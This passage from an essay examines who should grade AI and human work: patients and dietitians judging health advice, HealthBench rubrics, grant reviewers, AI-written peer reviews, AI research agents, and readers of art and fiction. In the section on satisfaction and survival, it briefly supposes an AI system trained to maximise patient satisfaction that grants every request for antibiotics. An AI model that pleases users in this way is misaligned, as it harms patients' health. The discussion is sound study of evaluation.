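| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions to the patient | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Understandable answer | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about diet safety at either stage. Before seeing the answers, none of them required the AI to ask the patient anything, whereas dietitians wanted to know about eating history, preferences and state of mind. A patient is unlikely to notice a missing question, because the answer looks complete without it.

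Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users put more emphasis on understandability and format. The numbers support this for format, but after seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandability as the lay users. Professionals who explain things to patients every day may be very good at noticing confusing explanations. With five people in each group, one dietitian who wrote many criteria could account for much of the difference, and the number of criteria doesn't show how much weight each person would give them.

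### When physicians disagree

One dietitian wanted the answer about Crohn's disease to set a daily fluid goal of one ounce for every two pounds of the patient's weight. If another dietitian considers this rule too crude, whether the answer passes will depend on who wrote the rubric.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which 262 physicians helped to build, faces this problem across 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 4 for plain language, and deducts 6 for suggesting a dangerous drug. An answer full of jargon that mentions only the ambulance scores 10 of 14 possible points, or 71%. A plainly written answer that recommends both the ambulance and the drug scores 8 of 14, or 57%. A physician who thought the drug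 could be fatal would want a much larger deduction, but the score depends on the rubric's points whether or not physicians agree on them.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply only to conversations where several physicians agreed they were relevant. Requiring agreement reduces the influence of any one physician's preferences, but it can leave out questions physicians disagree on, and those may matter a great deal to the patient.

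Physicians can also agree on a criterion but disagree about whether an answer meets it. OpenAI compared an AI grader's verdicts on the consensus criteria with physicians' verdicts, using a score on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The AI grader scored 0.71 overall and outscored the average physician in five of the seven themes, so physicians did not match their colleagues' verdicts especially well. The AI grader had the advantage of a precise criterion.

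AI judges have done less well when they had to form an overall preference. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), experts and AI judges chose the better of two answers. The AI agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Satisfaction and survival

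If physicians disagree about whether care was good, one can ask the patient, as hospitals and insurers have done for decades. Joshua Fenton and colleagues tested this practice in *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), using survey data on nearly 52,000 American adults. The patients had rated their care overall and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time.

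The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. Their risk of death during the follow-up period was 26% higher, after adjustment for factors including health and chronic illness. This may be because doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs the patients don't need. A patient with a viral sore throat may be happier with a doctor who prescribes antibiotics than with one who explains why they won't work.

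But the study was observational, and critics pointed out that the causation could run the other way. Seriously ill people see their doctors more and may have more reason to be grateful to them, and survey questions about health measure only part of how ill someone is. In 2013, Matthew Manary and colleagues objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the survey had asked about care in general rather than a particular visit. They argued that well-timed questions about specific interactions are more informative. That year, Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care.

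Fenton's result therefore does not show that satisfying patients harms them. But patients can be highly satisfied and still have poor outcomes, and a developer who trained an AI system to maximise satisfaction could end up with one that grants every request for antibiotics.

### Who should grade what

Patients are the best graders of whether they understood the advice, whether the doctor or AI treated them with respect, and whether they can follow the plan. A physician may approve a diet that a night-shift worker can't keep to. Patients' behaviour is still better evidence than their opinions, and researchers can ask them to explain the advice in their own words, then check a month later whether they followed it. The laypeople rated their willingness to follow AI advice 4.00 out of 5, but this measured only what they intended to do.

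Physicians should grade correctness and omissions, preferably with an answer key, as the specialists who graded AMIE did. If a later test or the course of the illness reveals the right diagnosis, that should override the opinions of both patients and physicians. Some questions can be graded without a panel. For example, in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's researchers tested knowledge of medicines with multiple-choice questions that pharmacists had validated.

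This division assumes that physicians can judge content without being influenced by its presentation, and there is reason to doubt that they can. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions with answers that doctors had posted on Reddit. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of evaluations and rated them as more empathetic. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. Some of the preference may be justified, but we can't tell from the study how much.

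The dietitians also changed their criteria after reading the AI's answers. None had initially written a criterion about formatting or encouragement. Afterwards, one asked for a bulleted list of foods and another for encouragement to make lasting changes, both of which had appeared in the answers they read. But reading the answers was also useful. One dietitian added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them.

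It would therefore make sense for physicians to list the essential points and dangerous errors before they see any answers, and to keep later additions on a separate list. An editor could rewrite the competing answers in the same plain style and remove repetition, while a second physician checks that the medical content has not changed. The physicians would grade these versions for correctness, and the patients would grade the originals. If the physicians then saw the originals and ranked them differently, the researchers would know that presentation had affected the ranking.

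## Scientific research: close specialists, original authors and journal editors

Physicians who grade a consultation can sometimes check it against the correct diagnosis, but new research has no known answer to check against. Funders and journals therefore look for the people who know the subject best. Those people may also be the applicant's rivals or friends, and they have usually spent years on one approach to the problem. Two studies of research grants measured how such closeness changes the grades.

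### Closer evaluators gave lower scores

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 evaluators graded 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, and evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names. Some evaluators had published on these diseases and others had no connection with them, but all were successful scientists, averaging 101 publications. The experiment therefore compared close experts with distant experts and included no laypeople.

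The researchers measured intellectual distance, or how far a proposal is from an evaluator's own expertise, with the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. For each keyword *k*, *p*ₖ is 1 if the proposal has it and 0 if not, and *e*ₖ is the number of the evaluator's papers that have it. Then

similarity = Σ*p*ₖ*e*ₖ / (√Σ*p*ₖ² × √Σ*e*ₖ²)

Suppose a proposal's keywords are insulin, obesity and mice. An evaluator with 30 papers on insulin, 20 on obesity and 10 on mice has a similarity to the proposal of 60 / (√3 × √1400), or 0.93. One with 10 papers on mice and 40 on cancer has a similarity of 0.14. The researchers converted such scores into percentiles, ranking pairs of evaluator and proposal from closest to most distant.

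Scores rose steadily with distance. The most distant evaluators gave about 0.9 to 1.1 points more than the closest ones, depending on the statistical controls. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Since the assignment was random, the distance must have caused the difference.

Boudreau and colleagues think close experts notice more of a proposal's strengths and flaws than others do, but that most of what only they notice is flaws. A proposal's promise is usually clear from the first page, while a weakness in the method may be visible only to someone who has tried it. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, because evaluators weren't especially harsh on proposals very close to their own work, where they would have had the most to lose from competition.

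The researchers had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't show directly that the harsher scores were more accurate. Their one piece of evidence is indirect. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores, instead of by all their evaluators' scores, moved each one 32 places on average. If the difference were only noise, removing the closest evaluators' individual quirks should have brought the two rankings together, but among the best proposals it pushed them further apart.

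Close graders' harshness puts a proposal at a disadvantage when other proposals get more distant graders. Suppose one proposal's graders are at the 10th percentile of distance and another's are at the 60th. Using the lower estimate of 0.86 points across the whole range, the first proposal loses 0.5 × 0.86, or 0.43 points, for having better-informed graders. A funder with many diabetes specialists on its panel could handicap diabetes research in this way. The funder could correct the scores for distance, as an exam board adds marks back for a strict examiner.

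The experiment also measured each proposal's novelty, as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. From the least to the most novel proposals, scores fell by an estimated 2.7 points. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the most novel proposals may really have been worse. Close and distant evaluators responded to novelty in much the same way, so if the low scores reflected a bias, using more distant experts would not have removed it.

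### What reviewers know and whom they favour

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists know who wrote the applications they discuss. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) found that committee members are both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013).

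Li's model of the trade-off has three steps:

1. A reviewer estimates how valuable an application is. The estimate is more precise if the application is related to the reviewer's own work.
2. The reviewer recommends the application if its expected value, plus a personal bonus *B* for related work, is higher than the value of spending the money elsewhere.
3. The committee, which knows that the reviewer may be biased, follows the recommendation only if recommended applications are still worth funding on average.

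In an example with invented numbers, funding applications are worth 90, 55 or 5, each equally often, and the money would be worth 60 elsewhere. A related reviewer can always tell the three kinds apart, while an unrelated reviewer recognises the best kind half the time and otherwise can't tell which kind an application is.

| Reviewer | Recommends | Average value the committee gets |
|---|---|---|
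| Unrelated | Half of the best applications | 65.0 |
| Related, no bias | All of the best | 70.0 |
| Related, *B* = 10 | The best and the middling | 68.3 |
| Related, *B* = 60 | Everything, so the committee ignores the advice | 60.0 |

With a bonus of 10, the reviewer gets applications worth 55 approved, because 55 + 10 is more than 60. That lowers the committee's result by 1.7 points on average, but the committee still does better than with the impartial reviewer who knows less. With a bonus of 60, nobody else benefits from the reviewer's knowledge.

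To find out which row is closest to reality, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications too. Applicants for the NIH's large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if they are turned down. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to the applicants' later papers and counted citations, using only papers published too early for the grant to have funded them.

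Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused closeness with quality. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. For instance, two committee members might have cited each of two applicants, but only one applicant had been cited by two permanent members.

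Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as raising an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the correlation between quality and funding was more than 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated, which would remove both the favouritism and the benefit of reviewers' knowledge, would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%. In the published article, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, which narrowly favours using the closest experts.

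Citations aren't a neutral measure here, because many of them come from the same circle of specialists. If a field overrates one kind of work, its reviewers will fund that work and its authors will cite it. Citations also leave out the people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may discourage students from minorities or rural institutions.

### Outside specialists

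Close evaluators were harsher in Boudreau's experiment and more generous at the NIH. The most obvious difference is that the NIH's reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together. The two studies also measured closeness differently. An evaluator can share a proposal's keywords without having heard of its author, while Li's related reviewers had read and cited the applicant's work. The results may differ because people are stricter when they know the subject but kinder when they know the person.

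This is a reason to use outside specialists, who know the subject but don't belong to the applicant's circle. A thyroid researcher in another country who has never worked with the applicant can still recognise an unreliable hormone test. If a small field has no such person, funders can hide the applicants' names, use graders at several distances from the applicants, and record each grader's distance so that they can correct for it.

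It also helps to collect grades before the graders talk to each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators had similar expertise to their own made no measurable difference, so a badly informed complaint could lower a score as much as a well-informed one.

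Funders could also ask about soundness and importance separately. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (Krummel, 2026) reports a trial of a new form of peer review, with 162 reviews, in which reviewers agreed more about a paper's quality than about its impact. A close specialist's opinion of the method is hard to replace, but a scientist from a neighboring field may be just as good a judge of whether the result will matter outside the specialty.

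### Three editors compare reviews

AI now also writes peer reviews, which raises the question of who can grade those reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they had received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether the human or AI review in each pair was better.

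*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, even when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. An AI judge may have other reasons to like AI reviews, so three former editors of leading journals also judged ten random pairs each. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the editors saw the two reviews side by side and didn't know that AI had written one of them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

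If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's share would be 69% to 96%, but they came from only three people. Each editor must have chosen the AI review at least six times, since the other two could account for at most 20 of the 26, so all three leaned toward AI. If only half of all editors did, three chosen at random would all lean that way one time in eight. At the usual 95% level, this result is compatible with as few as 29% of editors preferring the AI reviews. It is therefore weak evidence about editors in general, though strong evidence about these three. It agrees with a smaller project at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

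Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors can't judge a review's scientific depth unless they have read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers have. An editor can see that a review is specific, well organised and polite, but has to read the relevant part of the paper to know whether, for example, a control group is too small, as the review claims. King and Worthington had each review's claims checked against the manuscript, which is better evidence of correctness than the editors' votes. The proportion of claims that were incorrect was about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

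Editors have plenty of evaluation experience and know which reviews help them reach a decision. But these reviews were for authors who wanted to improve a draft, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers got better. Authors have judged AI reviews elsewhere, with mixed results. Heng Li describes one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Another study took place at an AI conference that gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review. Authors there preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but complained of nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgement of the big picture. Authors know their papers better than anyone, but they may prefer whichever review means less work for them.

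### Forty-five scientists check each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used graders who could check the substance. They divided human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours grading them, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They asked up to three questions about each one:

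1. Is it correct, or has the reviewer misread the paper?
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not worth including?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but made up for it because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. An editor choosing between two whole reviews would probably notice the better support but not the extra mistakes.

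The comparison disadvantages the human reviewers in one way and favors them in another. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. If a human reviewer makes five excellent points and mentions four typos, only 56% of the review's criticisms are excellent. An AI reviewer that makes only the same five points scores 100%, although the author gets more help from the human. The human score, however, comes from the best of up to three reviewers, picked after the grading, so it is higher than a typical reviewer's.

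The scientists could probably also tell which criticisms were the AI's, because each had a labelled claim and a series of quotations from the paper or its code. That format makes it easy to score well on evidence, but it also makes the evidence easier to check, so the advantage is partly deserved.

Two AI reviewers of the same paper raised the same issue in 21% of criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three AI models would therefore get less varied opinions, even if each AI review was better.

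### Authors grade attempts at their own question

Someone who has just answered a research question is the closest possible expert on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

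| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The authors' knowledge shows in their comments. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer with only a few hours and no experience of the question might have accepted the conclusion as a careful negative result.

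Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, chance alone would produce disagreement on 37.5%, so kappa is only (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.33. At that acceptance rate, each committee rejects half the papers the other accepts. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers to peer review and announce only the acceptances.

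The original authors also had a stake in the outcome. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach, which the agent might not have taken. Few researchers would enjoy learning that an agent could do the same work in six days. Berg's circus creators were good at judging other people's acts but overrated their own. The graders also coauthored the evaluation, and some of its leaders are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

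The authors' stake probably didn't decide the result in this case. They praised the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, which hostile graders would have been less likely to do. AI reviewers found many of the same faults, though they listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints and mostly recommended a "weak reject". Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have got them rejected unread.

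With a borderline paper, it would be much harder to separate the authors' knowledge from their loyalty to their own approach. One solution would be to give an outside specialist both the agent's paper and the original, in the same format and without names, before the original becomes public. The authors could separately list the factual and logical errors in the agent's paper, and the specialist could check each one. This would use the authors' knowledge without giving them the final decision. But it would take days of an expert's time for every paper, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two even without this step.

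### Ideas before and after the work

Grading research before anyone has done it is harder still. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, Stanford University, 2024) compared proposals by 49 researchers in language technology with proposals an AI system wrote on the same topics. An AI model put all the proposals into one style so that the quality of the writing would not reveal who wrote them. When 79 specialists graded them blind, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference was not significant.

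Although the graders were experts in the field and the presentation was the same for everyone, they agreed with one another only 56% of the time, on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers tested how some of these ideas held up when people carried them out. They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one either an AI idea or a human idea. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

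With 43 projects, that final lead is uncertain, but the larger fall is hard to dismiss because people were assigned to ideas at random. The first graders were not necessarily careless. A specialist can tell whether a proposal is new by comparing it with the existing literature, but a grade for effectiveness is a forecast, because nobody knows yet whether the method works. The AI's proposals apparently sounded more likely to work.

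The same limit applies to the medical proposals. Boudreau's evaluators may have been wrong to mark down the most novel ones, or they may have correctly guessed that most would fail. The only way to find out is to carry them out. Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours, so no funder can do this for every application. But seed grants, such as those that followed the medical school's competition, pay for a first set of data at a fraction of the cost of a full project. Specialists can then use those data to grade the project again.

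## Fiction and visual art: trained writers, curators and the public

Grades of fiction and visual art partly measure the grader's taste. Experiments can eventually show whether a research method works, but they can't show that a reader was wrong to prefer one story to another. The grades are still meaningful, because people agree about pictures and stories more often than chance would predict, and most of them give similar ratings when they see the same work again. Researchers can use these two kinds of consistency to estimate how much of a rating comes from shared taste, how much from private taste and how much from noise.

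### Shared taste, private taste and noise

If most people give a story 7 out of 10 and Ben gives it 3, he may dislike that kind of story, or he may have been tired. One round of ratings can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to ask Ben again. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, had people rate photographs of faces twice, a week apart, and then split the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) into four main parts:

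variance = *S* + *P* + *G* + *N*

*S* is shared taste, and it is large when the faces differ a lot in their average ratings. *P* is private taste, which covers lasting departures from those averages, as when one person always likes a particular face more than others do. *G* is generosity, because some people give higher ratings to everything. *N* is noise, the change between one person's two ratings of the same face. The private share of taste is then

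private share = *P* / (*P* + *S*)

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate two stories twice:

| Reader | Story A, first and second rating | Story B, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 7 | 1, 3 |
| Ben | 3, 5 | 7, 5 |

The mean of all eight ratings is 5. Story A averages 6 and story B averages 4, each 1 point from the mean, so *S* is 1² = 1. Anna and Ben both average 5, so *G* is 0. If they had the same taste, each would give about 6 to A and 4 to B. Anna's averages are 8 and 2 and Ben's are 4 and 6, always 2 points away, so *P* is 2² = 4. Each single rating is 1 point from that reader's own average for the story, so *N* is 1. The private share is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Story A wins on average, although Ben prefers story B. (With real samples, researchers correct these estimates, because some of the noise leaks into the averages.)

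In Hönekopp's three experiments, the private share for faces was between 44% and 56%. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 of each, and about half of the women rated them by their own taste:

| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
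| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise and small differences between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Private share of taste | 74% | 36% |

Some researchers also count how generously a person rates as private taste, since someone who gives low ratings may really like the pictures less. This raises the private shares to 79% and 44%.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) used correlations to extend the comparison to landscapes and buildings. If people agree strongly with their own earlier ratings but weakly with one another, the difference is private taste. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) puts agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8%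 for visual art. (These percentages are on a different scale from those in the table.) People's own repeat ratings were about equally consistent for all four, so carelessness does not explain the low agreement about art. Participants could also press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen longer (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). This measure of what people wanted to look at also showed most agreement about faces and little about art.

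An average rating can be highly reliable even when individual raters agree very little. Hönekopp points out that if the ratings of 80 people correlate at only 0.10, their average still has a reliability of 0.90. In Leder's study, any two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2, yet the group's average had a reliability of 0.92. The average ranking would still be a poor guide to what any particular visitor likes.

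The private share also depends on which works researchers include. Hönekopp reanalysed the faces in two sets, one with middling average ratings and the other with the highest and lowest. Private taste accounted for 84% of taste in the first set and 35% in the second. The absolute size of private taste hardly changed (0.64 and 0.68), while shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26. The same probably applies to judging AI writing. Readers could easily agree that a skilled novelist writes better than an early language model, then disagree a lot about two accomplished pieces of prose, even if their taste hasn't changed. Falling agreement may therefore mean that AI has caught up rather than that the graders have become worse.

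The other half of Leder's participants rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. The Remote Labor Index similarly had its graders imagine a reasonable client, to keep their own preferences out of the grade. Leder's instruction reduced the private share for paintings only from 74% to 68%. For faces, the share fell from 36% to 27%, and the average ratings from the two halves of the sample correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.64 for paintings. People seem to know much better what others find attractive in a face than what others like in an abstract painting. Asking a grader to judge a logo or an illustration for an imagined client may therefore leave most of the grader's own taste in the grade.

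### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity have usually asked experts to grade it. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, which works as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people with training and experience in the field, often about ten of them.
2. Each judge works alone and never discusses the pieces with the others.
3. The judges rate how creative each piece is compared with the others in the set. They use their own sense of what is creative, without a definition, a rubric or any training from the researchers.
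4. The researchers check that the judges agree well enough, and then average their ratings.

In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) compare the technique to a prize committee, which doesn't choose a novel by adding up points from a checklist. They report that its reliability is generally between 0.80 and 0.90. As with comparative judgement, the ratings don't show whether even the best piece in a set is good.

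According to Cseh and Jeffries in *A scattered CAT*, Amabile argues that experts in a field largely share an unspoken idea of what is creative. If so, their agreement is evidence that they have recognised creativity. But experts could also agree because they went to the same schools and read the same magazines, and Amabile's technique has no independent measure of creativity to reveal such a shared bias. Kaufman and colleagues accept that standards change over time and that the experts of the day are only the best judges available. That makes expert agreement a reasonable basis for awarding a prize this year, but a weaker one for saying that experts are right and the public is wrong.

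As Stemler and Kaufman (2020) note in *Are Creative People Better than Others at Recognizing Creative Work?*, the technique also assumes that people who are good at something will be excellent judges of it. Berg's findings on circus creators partly support this, since the creators forecast the success of other people's acts well but overrated their own.

### How closely novices match experts

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tested whether other people give the same ratings. For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave college students ten minutes to write a science-fiction poem modelled on the haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated 205 of the poems. A 2009 study repeated the comparison with short stories, using ten professional writers as the experts. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), also by Kaufman,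 Baer and colleagues, added "quasi-experts", people with some relevant experience but no standing as experts, and a second kind of work, mousetrap designs.

| Work and experts | Other graders | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, 10 poets | 106 students | 0.22 |
| Stories, 10 writers | 106 students | 0.72 |
| Stories, 10 writers | Random groups of 10 students | 0.56 on average |
| Stories, 10 writers | 10 students training to teach English | 0.77 |
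| Stories, 10 writers | 9 English teachers | 0.86 |
| Stories, 10 writers | 12 students of creativity research | 0.91 |
| Mousetraps, 15 engineers | 31 first-year engineering students | 0.52 |
| Mousetraps, 15 engineers | 274 psychology students | 0.29 |

Noise does not explain the gap between students and poets. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both panels' averages were free of noise:

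corrected correlation = *r* / √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

The poets' average ratings had a reliability of 0.832, and the students' had a reliability of 0.935. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between them only slightly, from 0.216 to 0.24 (0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935)). The students as a group had a fairly definite taste in poems that differed from the poets' taste. For stories, the same correction raises the 2009 correlation from 0.71 to 0.77.

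Kaufman and colleagues suggest that novices agree with experts more about stories than about poems because most people read fiction and few read poetry. This is plausible, but two kinds of writing are too few to establish it. Students also wrote the stories in ten minutes, and some must have been much worse than others. Hönekopp's result suggests that readers and writers would agree less about a shortlist for a literary prize.

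The English teachers and the students of creativity research were good substitutes for the writers. If a study of AI fiction aims to reproduce what professional writers think, nine English teachers may therefore be more useful than a hundred members of the public. Substitutes seemed to do less well in engineering, but the mousetrap study can't show whether engineering students are good substitutes, because participants rated only five mousetraps. With five objects, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.52 runs from about −0.67 to 0.96.

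Training may also narrow the gap. Stephen Dollinger and Michelle Shafran showed five people with backgrounds in psychology some drawings that artists had already rated. The group's ratings of 20 new drawings then correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. The group had learned to apply a standard set by others, as had the graduates who learned to mark English tests.

### Early comparisons of AI and human writing

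In 2021 Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate stories by people and by GPT-2, a model that often lost the thread of its own story. When rating stories one at a time, the teachers distinguished the model's stories from the human ones, but the crowd workers did not, even after strict screening. The crowd workers' judgements improved when they saw a human story alongside the model's, so part of the problem was that they lacked the standard for comparison that teachers gain from years of reading pupils' work. GPT-2 is now obsolete, but a grader who can't recognise an incoherent story would be of little use for judging which of two good ones is better.

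In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Édouard Machery asked 1,634 people whether poems were by well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, or by ChatGPT imitating them. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, other participants rated the AI poems higher on average. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand and that readers mistook the difficulty of the poets' work for AI incoherence.

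The study did not have poets rate the same poems, and the correlation of 0.22 suggests that poets would have ranked them differently. The result is good evidence about which poems casual readers enjoy on first reading, but weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote better poems than Plath, because many poems reward a second reading and participants in an online study have little reason to give them one.

### Trained writers and general readers

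In a larger study, trained writers and members of the public graded the same prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and were paid $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the excerpt's content.

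The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts blind. For each pair, three writers and 19 general readers said which excerpt was better written. Readers also judged which was closer to the author's style, with the author's original passage for comparison. The writers never judged their own work.

In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the excerpts imitated. They paired the new AI excerpts with the same human ones, and 21 general readers now judged each pair.

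The article reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*) / *p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that AI wins 58% of the time, or 1.4 times as often as the human writer. The table converts all the results in this way:

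| How often readers chose the AI excerpt (odds ratio) | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Better written, AI with instructions only | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Closer to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Better written, AI trained on the author's books | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

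Before the AI received extra training, trained writers and general readers disagreed about whether it wrote better than human writers, so the result would have depended on who did the grading. After the training, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a wider margin.

Clichés explain some of the difference. An automatic detector classified 97% of the first AI excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the later ones. Trained writers tended to like an early excerpt less the more machine-like the detector rated it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. General readers did not mark such excerpts down. A phrase that writers have seen in many workshop stories may seem vivid to people who read less fiction, and neither group is wrong.

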